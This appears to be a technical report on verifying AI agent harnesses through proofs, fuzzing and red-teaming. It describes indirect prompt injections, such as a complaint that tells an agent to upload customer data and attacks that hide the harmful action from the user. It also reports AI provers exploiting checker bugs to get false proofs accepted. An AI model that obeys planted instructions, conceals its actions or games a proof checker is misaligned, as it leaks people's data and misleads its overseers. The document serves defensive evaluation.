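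Many of the shim-layer bugs came from false assumptions about the environment. Verdi's server code assumed that one read from the network would return a client's whole request, and the server crashed when only part of a request had arrived. Chapar's algorithms assume a reliable network, but its servers communicated by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. When Verdi restarted and could not open a file because of a temporary error, it treated the file as nonexistent and continued without the data. Another Verdi crash occurred in code that Coq had generated from a verified function. The function was correct, but the proof did not cover memory use, and the code ran out of memory when one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind.

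A harness has a shim layer too. In the PocketFlow proof, it includes the code that turns the model's text into typed actions and whatever opens the file after the boundary has approved the path.

The specification bugs did no damage by themselves, but they meant that the proofs covered less than a user might expect. IronFleet's code prevented a repeated request from taking effect twice. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch this protection off, and the verifier still accepted the program. The developers replied that they had known their definition of correctness did not include this property, and they added a comment to the code saying so. Even if their definition was reasonable, a user who assumed that the proof covered repeated requests would have been wrong. Without this protection, an agent that issues refunds could pay a customer twice.

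An example client program in Chapar checked a condition it had just established, so the check could never fail. The predicate in the PocketFlow experiment was vacuous in the same way.

The tool bugs were more alarming because together they could make any program appear verified. IronFleet's build tool misread the verifier's output when the underlying prover crashed, and reported success even for a program that asserted a falsehood. The software also shipped with incompatible libraries that made the prover crash. Neither fault was in the part of the verifier that reasons about proofs.

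Fonseca and colleagues did not look for bugs in the operating system, the core of the verifier or the hardware, so their results cannot show that these are safe to trust. Three research prototypes are also a small sample. The absence of protocol bugs is still impressive, because one year of bug reports for four mature unverified systems included 12. One mistake is enough to cause a bug in the shim layer, but a fault in a proved component survives only if the developers also make a matching mistake in the specification or the verifier.

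### Attempts to break proved code

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested a verified compiler along with others. They generated random C programs with their tool, Csmith, compiled each program with several compilers and compared the output. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years, they reported more than 325 bugs to 11 compiler teams. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

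One of the 11 was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that compilation preserves a program's meaning. Csmith found six bugs that made CompCert produce wrong programs, all in its front end, the unverified part that first processes the source code. Two further bugs arose because CompCert's description of a processor omitted a limit on the size of a number. The assembler, a separate tool, caught the resulting bad instructions. Testing also produced a handful of crashes. But after about six CPU-years, the team had found no bugs in the middle stages, which optimise the program, though every other compiler had bugs there.

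That absence is strong evidence, because Yang and colleagues designed Csmith mainly to find bugs in those stages. An audit can also shrink the trusted base as well as describe it. The bug reports led CompCert's main developer to extend the proof to more of the front end, and by early 2011 the development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no mistranslations.

A more recent test involved lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a blogger set a Claude agent to attack the program in April 2026. The blogger first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not learn that the code was verified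 and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, totaling 105,823,818 executions, and found no memory fault in the verified code.

It did find two faults elsewhere. One was a memory fault in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses, and affected every version of Lean released up to then. The other was in lean-zip's archive reader, which had no theorems. A small malformed file could make the reader run out of memory and crash.

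In the Hacker News thread *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (bumbledraven, 2026), several readers objected that the blog's title was unfair because the proof had never been wrong. They were right, since neither fault contradicts the theorem. One reader added that the test did not appear to check the theorem, because a counterexample would have to be data that came back changed after compression and decompression. The 105.8 million executions are mainly evidence about memory safety, which Claude's assessment, quoted in the blog, credits to Lean's type system. The clean result therefore supports the choice of language at least as much as it supports the proof.

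Another reader noticed that the theorem doesn't cover decompressing data that never went through the compressor, which is the kind of data an attacker would supply. So the objection supports the theorem but not the wider claim that lean-zip is safe for files from strangers. The mail-order company is in the same position as lean-zip's users because it runs the whole harness, not just the part with theorems.

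### When the checker accepts a falsehood

The cases so far mostly give no reason to suspect the core of the proof checker, but the next one does. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. An AI system had helped produce the disproof, which Lean accepted even though it was invalid. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan traced the error to a missing check in Lean's kernel, the core of its proof checker. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, reported the flaw on a public security mailing list on 2 August, with a demonstration in which Lean accepted that 0 = 1.

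Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explained the flaw in a postmortem, excerpted in skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. It was a programming error in the kernel, not a contradiction in Lean's theory, and the developers had a fix ready an hour after the report. Exploiting it required a program that ran inside Lean and passed a malformed definition straight to the kernel, bypassing the normal processing of source code that would have caught it. An honest developer was therefore unlikely to prove something false by accident. The risk was greater for anyone who accepted a proof from a source they had no reason to trust.

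Checking a proof with a separately written kernel is the usual protection against such errors, but here the false proof also passed nanoda, the main independent checker. According to the postmortem, the copy of nanoda was a week out of date and had an unrelated bug, which the proof also exploited. A current copy would have rejected the proof. Another checker, lean4lean, shared the kernel's flaw because its developers had carried over the relevant code. Independent checkers therefore help only to the extent that they are up to date and really independent.

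A week before the July flaw was fixed, Lean's developers had repaired another kernel bug, found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Brossard quotes de Moura as saying of the July bug, "This is going to keep happening." In September, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) announced fixes for three more ways to prove a falsehood, all found with OpenAI's internal models. The independent checkers' results varied. Nanoda caught the exploits of one flaw but accepted a false proof based on another. The last flaw was in the Lean runtime and did not affect kernels that run without it.

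Some Lean proofs use native evaluation, a shortcut in which compiled code does a calculation and the kernel accepts the answer without checking it. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits reported in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* that, in an extreme case, the compiled version of one text-handling function gave a different answer from its logical definition. The company used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The kernel worked as designed, and proofs that avoid native evaluation were not at risk.

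However, the mismatch matters for a harness written in Lean even if its proof avoids native evaluation. The theorem describes the logical definitions, while the company runs compiled code. If the two differ in a function that the boundary uses, the boundary may make a decision that the theorem rules out.

Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, which are statements accepted without proof. Three axioms are standard. The list exposed Trail of Bits' trick, because native evaluation adds another axiom, but the list for Brossard's proof that 0 = 1 was empty. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore recommends a tool called comparator for proofs that might be malicious. Someone the user trusts writes down the theorem to be proved, and comparator checks that the submitted proof proves exactly that theorem and uses only permitted axioms. It builds the proof in a sandbox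 and can check it with several kernels. The table shows which problems each check can reveal.

| Problem | Axiom listing | Several independent kernels | Comparison with a trusted statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished proof or added axiom | Yes | Not by themselves | No |
| Bug in one kernel | No | Yes, unless the others have bugs that the same proof can exploit | No |
| Wrong answer from compiled code used in a proof | Shows that the proof relies on compiled code | Cannot confirm the answer | No |
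| Submitted theorem differs from the one requested | No | No | Yes |
| Requested theorem does not express the safety claim | No | No | No |

Comparator itself adds to the trusted base, since its own code and sandbox must work.

These precautions matter for harness proofs because AI models now write many of them. The Lean guide classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious, along with deliberate forgeries. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports at least three supposed proofs by an AI model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, that passed because of a bug in older versions of Lean. It also warns that AI provers will exploit any loophole that increases their reward. A model can do this without intending harm, because training that rewards accepted proofs also rewards false ones that the checker accepts.

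### Questions to ask of any proof

In all these cases, proof removed faults from the part it was applied to, or at least left none that testers could find. The remaining risk was in the interfaces, the specifications and the foundations. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) surveys more than 30 verified systems in use and draws a similar distinction. It avoids calling any program "bug-free" because a proof is always relative to a specification and a set of hypotheses.

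The following audit questions are based on that pattern. If the vendor cannot answer one, the harness may still be safe, but the assumption it tests is unsupported and is part of the residual risk.

1. What does the theorem rule out, in plain words, and which change to the harness would make the proof fail? This question tests whether the policy in the proof is the one the company needs. A reviewer can disable a protection and run the verifier again. If the proof still passes, it did not depend on that protection. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that makes such changes at random. Depending on the function, it needed an average of between 18 and 8,015 attempts to reproduce the IronFleet problem, so it helps to know which protections matter. They also recommend that somebody other than the specification's author write these tests.

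2. Which unproved code connects the theorem to real effects, and who has tested it? For the office agent, this includes the parser for tool calls, the file reader and the web client. It is a good place to start because the interface components in Fonseca and colleagues' study usually had only a few hundred lines. Their test kit, which concentrated on these components, could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. The reviewer should also ask for a list of every route by which the agent can affect the world.

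3. How far down does the proof go, and what supports the layers below? Most harness proofs stop above the compiler, runtime and operating system. It is possible to go further. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a proof, written with AI agents, that covers the small operating system xv6 down to its machine instructions. The project took 102 days and about 1.6 million lines of proof for 6,657 lines of code, and it uncovered 11 bugs in xv6. It also uncovered a bug in the formal model of the processor, which was itself part of the trusted base. The lower layers of a harness will usually have to rely on testing and prompt security updates instead.

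4. Which checker accepted the proof, in which version, and which axioms does the theorem use? Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844* lists Lean versions before 4.32.2 as affected by the July kernel flaw, so a proof that only an older version has checked needs checking again. This is far less work than proving the theorem again. A good answer is as specific as the one in *Keel* (2026), which presents a verified proof checker for use inside the Linux kernel. The theorems about its checker depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The link to its C code also depends on two axioms about external functions and embedded machine instructions.

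5. Has anyone outside the vendor checked the proof with independent kernels? Size is a poor excuse for not doing so. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026), an audit of the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, cites a run in which nanoda checked 1,484,729 declarations without an error. The company should keep its copies of the checkers current and write the theorem statement itself, or have somebody it trusts write it.

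6. Does the verification process fail when it should? Fonseca and colleagues suggest giving it a program that is deliberately wrong and interrupting the prover partway through. If the process reports success in either case, its earlier successes mean little. They advise running these tests in the environment that builds the product, at least whenever it builds a version for release.

7. Is the code that passed the check the code that runs? The vendor should record the exact version of the proof, the source code and the tools, and show how the product was built from them. Hand-made changes after verification, a different compiler or an updated library can each break this link without affecting the proof. The company can then compare that record with its installed harness, including the policy and any tools that it has added.

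## What fuzzing shows about the code that enforces a policy

Fuzzing is the usual way to check the parts of a harness that nobody has proved correct. It can test the compiled program itself, but it covers only the inputs it generates and finds only the failures its check can detect.

### How a fuzzer works

A fuzzer repeatedly generates an input, runs the program on it, and checks whether the run failed. For the office agent, the program could be the code that turns the model's text into a tool call, and the input could be a random string. Almost no random string is a well-formed tool call, so millions of runs would mostly trigger the first error message and barely test the rest of the code.

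Coverage feedback reduces this problem. The tester compiles the program with extra instructions that record which branches each input reaches. When an input reaches a new branch, the fuzzer saves it, then randomly changes saved inputs to make new ones. Böhme and Cadar (2020) explain in *Fuzzing* that this lets the fuzzer work gradually deeper into the code. Fuzzers with such feedback are called "greybox", and those without it are called "blackbox". Böhme and Falk (2020) report in *Fuzzing* that Google had been fuzzing on more than 25,000 machines since 2016 and had found about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser and 11,000 in over 160 open-source projects.

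The errors a fuzzing campaign can find depend on its oracle, the check that decides whether a run failed. In crash fuzzing, a run fails if the program crashes. Testers often add sanitizers, which insert extra checks into the program, such as checks for reads of memory it shouldn't touch. Crash fuzzing is easy to set up because the tester doesn't have to define correct behaviour, but for the same reason it misses the errors that matter most in a boundary. If the office agent's boundary approves a path outside the complaints folder, nothing crashes, so the fuzzer counts the run as a success.

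Property-based testing checks a general statement about the program's behaviour. For the office agent, the statement might be that every path the boundary allows leads to a file inside the folder. The tester has to come up with the statement, but not the right answer for each input.

Differential testing gives the same input to two programs that should behave alike and reports any disagreement. Csmith tested compilers this way. The second program can also be a simple model with proved properties, and each agreement is then a small piece of evidence that the production code has those properties too.

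### Cedar's proved model and its production code

AWS customers write policies for the AgentCore gateway in Cedar, an open-source language. Each Cedar policy permits or forbids certain requests, and Cedar allows a request only if at least one permit applies and no forbid does. In AWS's example, a retailer has one rule that permits refunds below $100 for gold customers and another that forbids refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers. The second rule overrides the first, so gold customers get no refunds.

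In *How We Built Cedar*, Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) describe how they checked the software that makes these decisions. They wrote a production version in 15,693 lines of the programming language Rust, and a 1,673-line model of it in Lean. The model leaves out optimisations, most diagnostic messages and the parser that reads the text of a policy. They then wrote 5,714 lines of proof about the model.

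Some of the theorems are about how Cedar decides a request. A forbid always overrides a permit, Cedar refuses any request that no policy permits, and the order of the policies makes no difference. These proofs are short. Most of the proof, 4,686 lines, is about the validator, which checks policies for mistakes, such as a misspelled attribute, before anyone uses them. If such a mistake causes an error during a decision, Cedar ignores the policy that contains it. If that policy is a prohibition, Cedar might then allow a request that the policy was meant to stop. The main theorem about the validator is that a policy it accepts will never cause a type error, provided that requests follow the declared data format.

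None of these theorems applies directly to the Rust code. The team considered proving the Rust code correct but judged the available tools too limited. They also considered running code generated from Lean but thought it would be hard to debug and maintain. They chose differential testing. Each test generates policies, data about users and resources, and a request, then gives them to both the Lean model and the Rust code. If the answers differ, at least one of the two is wrong. In 2024, each test target ran for six hours a day. *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs* (Pant, 2026), a talk by a leader of formal verification teams at AWS, gives a later figure of about 100 million tests a night. AWS releases a new version only when the model and the code agree and, according to Lean's website, the model and proofs are up to date.

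Random, unrelated policies, data and requests make poor test inputs, because most of the policies refer to users or attributes that don't exist and the tests mainly exercise error handling. The team's main generator therefore creates a data format, then data that fits it, and then policies and requests that use that data. Even so, 35.5% of the conditions in its policies were just "true" or "false". The team added another generator, which cut that share to 9.7%. They also found that a generator could reach every line of the code while many of its inputs still tested only error handling. Line coverage alone is therefore weak evidence that a vendor has tested a boundary well.

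### What the proofs and tests found

Work on the proofs revealed four bugs, all in the validator. One made it run forever on certain inputs. The tests found 21 more.

| What the test checked | Type of test | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| Production code and model make the same decision (one policy with conditions) | Differential | 6 |
| Production code and model make the same decision (several policies without conditions) | Differential | 0 |
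| Production validator and model agree | Differential | 4 |
| A policy is unchanged after printing and parsing | Property-based | 6 |
| A policy is unchanged after printing, formatting and parsing | Property-based | 2 |
| Policies that pass the validator cause no type errors | Property-based | 3 |
| The parser handles random bytes safely | Crash | 0 |

Not all 21 bugs were security holes. The two formatter bugs only deleted comments. At least one of the ten disagreements between the two versions came from an error in the model, which rejected a valid way of writing an internet address. Other bugs were more serious. For example, the parser misread some text patterns, so a policy could have matched different names from the ones its author intended.

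Testing also had more chances than proof to find bugs, so the counts don't show that it is five times as good. Eight of the 21 bugs were in code for reading, printing and formatting policies, which has no Lean model and so gave the team nothing to prove. Testing found the three violations of the validator's main property before the team had finished proving that property. Testing a statement first takes little effort and can keep a team from trying to prove something false.

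Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that their tests missed, which are at least as useful for judging a clean result as the bugs the tests found. Three needed inputs that the generators did not produce, or were very unlikely to. One of these was the validator's endless loop, which the proof work caught. Another was an error in the production code for the "in" operation, which policies use to check whether a user belongs to a group, so the error could give the wrong person access. Three more bugs were in functions that the tests never called. The last three involved malformed policies or data formats, which the generators did not systematically produce. One of them crashed the parser, although the parser's crash test had found nothing.

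A company that relies on a fuzzing campaign should ask which bugs the campaign missed as well as which it found. A vendor that has no list of missed bugs may not have looked for any.

### Comparing two engines on live requests

AWS has an authorization engine separate from Cedar, which controls access to more than 200 of its cloud services and makes over a billion decisions a second. In *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues describe how they spent four years replacing that engine with a verified version. They wrote the new engine in Dafny, proved that it matched a formal specification, and compiled it to Java with their own compiler. Their proof is therefore more closely linked to the production code than Cedar's is, although the link depends on that compiler.

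The specification was harder to trust. Customers had relied on the old engine for about a decade, and the new one had to make the same decisions, even in undocumented edge cases. The team first compared an early specification with the old engine on generated inputs and found 13 differences.

The team then shadow tested the new engine by running it beside the old one on live requests, with only the old engine's answers taking effect. They started with 0.1% of the samples and gradually raised the share to 100%. This exposed seven more mismatches, all caused by errors or gaps in the specification and none by the proofs or tools. In one case, the team had dropped milliseconds from dates to simplify the proofs, assuming that nobody would need them, and the two engines gave different answers in some circumstances as a result.

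The final version agreed with the old engine on about 10¹⁵ live samples, which is less than 12 days of traffic at a billion requests a second. This scale was necessary because a disagreement on just one request in a trillion would occur about every 17 minutes. After the switch, the old engine ran as the shadow for a month, again with no differences.

This is probably the strongest published testing evidence for an authorization engine. It shows that the two engines agree on real requests from AWS's customers, but not that their decisions were right, because the new engine would have to copy any flaw in the old one to pass. A new agent harness usually has no trusted predecessor, so its developers could compare it only with a model they wrote themselves.

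### Fuzzing a whole agent

The tests of Cedar and its larger relative cover only the engine that makes the decision. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) tested entire agent applications, including the model and its tools. The system looks for sequences of tools through which untrusted content could reach a high-impact operation, such as running code. It then gets the agent to carry out the sequence and automatically checks whether the unsafe effect occurred.

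A fuzzing study of 20 popular open-source applications, with 998 tools in total, confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the applications. Of these vulnerabilities, 302 required more than one tool. A boundary that judges each call separately may allow all the calls involved, because each can look reasonable by itself, as when an agent downloads a file, saves it and later runs it. Tether is designed to solve this problem by tracking where data came from.

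The study found 365 vulnerabilities but didn't estimate how often ordinary use or a real attack would trigger one. To expose weaknesses in the tools, the test also bypassed the model's refusals. This is the right test for a company that treats the model as untrusted, but it provides little evidence of how often the complete agent would do harm.

Testing a whole agent also takes a lot of computation, because each test has to run a language model. Wu and colleagues confirmed about three vulnerabilities per million tokens. Cedar's model typically decides a test case in 6 microseconds, and its production code in 10. A whole agent therefore can't be tested as many times as its policy engine, so a very small failure probability based on fuzzing will normally apply only to the engine.

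### What a campaign that finds nothing supports

If a fuzzer runs for a day and finds no failure, the next input might still reveal a bug. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) estimates this risk with a method that ecologists use to count species. If an ecologist catching insects in a forest has seen many species only once, the forest probably contains many others that the ecologist has not seen. In fuzzing, each input corresponds to an insect, and its path through the program corresponds to the insect's species.

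Let n be the number of inputs so far, and let f₁ be the number of paths that exactly one input has taken. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input takes a new path is

U ≈ f₁ / n.

According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, Alan Turing and I. J. Good invented estimators of this kind for events not yet observed. Let pᵢ be the chance that an input takes path i. If the inputs are independent, the chance that exactly one of n inputs takes this path is n·pᵢ·(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Summing over all paths gives the expected value of f₁, and dividing by n leaves the sum of pᵢ·(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Each term is the chance that the first n − 1 inputs miss path i and the nth takes it, so on average f₁/n equals the chance that the nth input takes a new path. When n is in the millions, the chance for the following input is almost the same.

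Böhme ran the greybox fuzzer AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used library for reading images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred once, so the estimated chance that the next input would show new behaviour was 447 / 63,600,000, or about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had occurred once, and the estimate had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. AFL had found no crash, and since a first crash would count as new behaviour, the estimate is also an upper bound on the chance that the next input causes one.

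The estimate is a probability per input, so it can seem more reassuring than it is. Eight in ten million means one new path for every 1.3 million inputs, and AFL generated that many in about 15 minutes. To turn the estimate into a yearly risk for a product, the company would need to know how many inputs the product will receive and how closely they resemble the fuzzer's, and it rarely knows the second.

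The calculation also assumes that the chances pᵢ stay fixed, but a greybox fuzzer changes them whenever it saves an input and generates new inputs from it. The chance of finding a particular error therefore rises during the campaign, an effect called adaptive bias. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk when there is adaptive bias. An engineer who trusts these estimators may stop a campaign that needs to run orders of magnitude longer.

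Something similar may have happened in the image library example. After a day, AFL had found about 5,100 paths, which by Böhme's estimate was 98% of the paths it could ever reach. That implies a total of about 5,200, but AFL had found 5,392 by the end of the week.

The estimate can also be too high. Many testers count branches or blocks of code rather than whole paths, and one input can reach many new blocks at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the first input reaches 23 blocks, so the formula gives an impossible probability of 23. The paper instead counts the inputs that reached at least one block no other input reached. In blackbox tests on eight programs, this cut the median error to a fifth.

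Residual risk is still hard to estimate for greybox fuzzing. In Lee and Böhme's tests, their improved estimator was too high by a factor of more than ten on average, and an older estimator was too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program. An estimate that is too high wastes computer time, while one that is too low makes untested software look safe. If a vendor quotes a residual risk from fuzzing, the company should ask which estimator produced it and whether the fuzzer adapted. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) still treats the question of when to stop as open. It proposes an experiment to test one suggested rule, which is to trust the estimate only after the number of program elements seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice.

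### The rising cost of each discovery

A vendor might respond to this uncertainty by buying more machines. Böhme and Falk studied how much that helps, using more than four years of processor time on almost 300 programs. Twice as many machines found the same known bugs in half the time. But finding each additional bug within a fixed time required multiplying the number of machines rather than adding a fixed number. If each new bug requires twice as many machines, ten more bugs require about a thousand times as many. These figures are optimistic because the study assumed machines can share their discoveries without overhead.

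This is partly good news for defenders, because a long fuzzing campaign can make further attacks by the same method very expensive. In an example from the paper, Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines, so it uses 2.5 million for a month and finds and fixes five critical bugs. An attacker with the same fuzzer and 5 million machines would then have at most about a 15% chance of finding another within a month.

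The attacker doesn't have to use the same method, though. Cedar's developers found bugs faster when they improved their generator, and an attacker can do that too. Because new bugs take more and more effort to find, a long period without discoveries is also weak evidence that no bugs are left. It may show only that this fuzzer has found nearly everything it can find with reasonable effort.

### Harms and inputs that fuzzing misses

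Fuzzing mainly supports the sub-claim that a harness enforces its policy correctly. It can also expose faulty foundations, such as the memory fault in Lean's runtime found during the lean-zip test. It provides much less evidence of complete mediation. AgentCore's policies apply only to tool calls that go through its gateway, so even a perfect result for Cedar would not cover a tool that the agent can reach some other way.

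Policy adequacy is harder still, because it has no general oracle. If the office agent sent a customer's address to the parcel carrier's approved site, Cedar's model and its production code would both allow the request, and the test would pass. The test would also pass for the retailer whose two rules block every refund for gold customers, because the model and the code would both correctly enforce a policy that nobody wanted. AWS uses mathematical analysis to catch some mistakes of this kind, such as a rule that allows every request because it covers orders of at least 100 items and also orders of fewer than 100. The analysis can't determine whether an address in an allowed message will harm someone. ChainFuzzer can detect some harms done through ordinary tools, but only because its developers specified in advance which effects to look for.

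Generated inputs also differ from an adversary's. Böhme notes that the statistical claims hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate, and they also depend on how often it generates them. Suppose one in 10¹⁵ of the fuzzer's requests would get past the boundary. At 100 million tests a night, the fuzzer would need about 27,000 years on average to find one. An attacker who understands the code might write such a request on the first try.

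## What adversarial red-teaming shows and how to read its numbers

Red-teamers adapt their attacks as they learn, so they can find inputs that a fuzzer would almost never generate. But the results depend on the attackers as well as the system, which makes red-team numbers easy to misread.

### The model, the harness and the two together

A red team can test whether the model attempts harm, whether the harness would stop it, or whether harm results when the two run together. Suppose somebody sends the mail-order company a complaint with a hidden instruction to upload the customer list to an outside website. The red team can test the model by showing it the complaint and checking whether it requests the upload. The tools can be fake, because the test ends when the model makes the request. The team can test the harness by submitting the forbidden upload to it directly, without the model. It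 can test both together by putting the complaint in the folder of a complete working copy of the system, with invented customers, and checking whether their data reaches the website.

A good result in one test is little evidence about the others. A model may refuse 999 of 1,000 malicious complaints while running in a harness with no working boundary, which lets the last one through. If a harness blocks every forbidden upload, the model may still keep attempting them, which would matter once somebody connected a tool that the boundary doesn't cover. The combined test comes closest to testing the company's claim, but a pass doesn't show which part prevented the harm. If the model refused every time, the red team never tested the boundary, and the result may not hold after a change of model.

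Multiplying the separate rates is also risky. If the model obeys 1% of malicious complaints and the boundary misses 1% of forbidden requests, the combined rate is one in 10,000 only if the two failures are unrelated. An attacker who can steer the model will try to choose a request that the boundary misses.

### Two public competitions

The AI security company Gray Swan has run two large competitions on its public platform. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the first, held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. Each scenario had simulated tools and a harmful goal, such as getting a medical assistant to reveal another patient's records. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed in every scenario. Attacks hidden in outside content succeeded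 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. Newer models have since replaced these, so the competition's rates are mainly of historical interest.

The second competition, with results published in March 2026, tested only attacks hidden in outside content. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models over three weeks. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a graphical interface. An attack succeeded only if it made the agent carry out a harmful action and left no sign of it in the agent's final message to the user. In total, 8,648 attempts succeeded, and the success rate by model ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

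The secrecy requirement lowers these rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those also met the conditions for the final message. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 carried it out in 1% to 3% of attempts. The higher figures, which count every harmful action, are the relevant ones for a company that wants to keep customer data inside, because the data has leaked even if the agent admits it afterwards.

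In other respects, the rules favoured the attackers. They could read the conversation up to the attack, and they knew exactly which action to aim for. A stranger who writes to the mail-order company knows neither. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. That is reasonable given how much the attackers knew, but a more skilled team might succeed more often with the same information. Most of the models also ran with extended reasoning switched off. For Kimi K2, the only model the researchers tested both ways, reasoning cut the success rate of reused attacks from 35% to 30%.

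Both competitions mainly measured the model's willingness to make harmful calls. They counted an attack as a success if the model issued the call, and neither set out to test a boundary that might have blocked it. The 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 is therefore not a leak rate for Claude Code or any other harness. Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading their rates as measures of security in real deployments, partly because participants spread their effort unevenly.

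They also promised quarterly updates. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a larger round that opened in October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes and new scenarios each week until 2 November. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that attacking agents now takes much more technical expertise than attacking chatbots did, so fewer people are able and willing to try. A lower success rate in a later round could therefore mean that the models have improved or that fewer skilled attackers took part. Including an old model in each new round would help to separate the two.

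### What a success rate counts

One competition can produce very different rates for the same model, depending on what the rate counts. The table gives three rates from the 2026 competition.

| Rate | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded | 35.1% | 100% |
| Share of selected attacks, each successful against some model, that worked when rerun | 2.5% | 45% |

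Both rows are accurate, so a vendor that wants to look safe could quote the first and a critic could quote the second. The first row averages over all the participants' attempts, including clumsy first drafts. The second shows in how many scenarios anyone reached the goal, after about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5.

The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. In the 2026 competition, participants could try an attack several times before asking for a verdict. Successes made up 3.2% of all tries but 12.8% of the attacks submitted for judging. Similarly, the 2025 competition's 62,000 successes are 3.4% of its 1.8 million attempts, but the paper gives an average success rate of 12.7%, probably because it defines the rate per user session and a session can contain several attempts.

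The rate the mail-order company needs depends on the kind of attacker it expects. If strangers send it untested malicious letters, the rate per attempt is a fair starting point, but the company must also estimate how many such letters it will receive. A determined attacker might instead practice on another copy of the same product and send only the letter that worked. The rate after many attempts would then be the better guide, even though the company's records would show only one.

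### Why a hundred attempts are not independent

Some developers report how the success rate grows with the number of attempts. On a benchmark of attacks that Gray Swan built from the 2025 competition, Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5% to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. If every attempt had the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

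1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.1% and n = 100, this gives 9.5%, well above the reported figure. The gap doesn't prove much by itself, because 0.1% is rounded. A true rate of 0.055% would also round to 0.1% and would give 5.4% after 100 attempts.

The figures for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, differ from what independent attempts would produce by more than rounding can explain. VentureBeat, citing the model's system card (the safety report that accompanies a release), reported that attacks on an agent with a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached 86% after ten, and success within 200 would have been practically certain.

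The most likely reason is that some targets are much harder than others. Suppose, using invented figures, that 8% of scenarios are vulnerable, with a 1.25% chance of success on each attempt, and the other 92% are immune. The average success rate is then 0.1% after one attempt and 5.7% after 100, close to what Anthropic reports for Opus 4.7. After 1,000 attempts, treating each one as an independent 0.1% chance gives 63%, but the rate in this example can never exceed 8%. A company that knows only the figures for one and 100 attempts can't tell which forecast is more accurate, so it should ask for the full curve of success rate against number of attempts.

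Success rates vary as much between attacks as between targets. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models they had succeeded against, at least half worked again. Most attempts against these models have almost no chance of succeeding, but a few are more likely than not to succeed, so a single average doesn't describe either group.

Learning can instead push the total above the prediction that assumes independent attempts, because attackers who study their failures improve their odds on later attempts. In the 2026 competition, successes against several models began to rise faster after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found a reusable strategy. A red team that stopped at 4,000 attempts would have reported these models as safer than they were.

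Because participants reused strategies, the 8,648 successes represent far fewer than 8,648 separate weaknesses. One participant submitted 63 nearly identical attacks, which together worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a larger set of attacks may just be the same attack repeated. The number of distinct causes is more useful to the company than the number of successes because it shows how much there is to fix.

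Repetition also makes the statistics look more precise than they are. Dziemian and colleagues report an attack success rate of 4.82% (95% confidence interval 4.68% to 4.96%) for agents that call tools. An interval that narrow makes sense only if the attempts were close to independent. A different group of attackers, with one more good idea or one fewer, could easily have a success rate outside it.

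### An attack that worked 24 times out of 25

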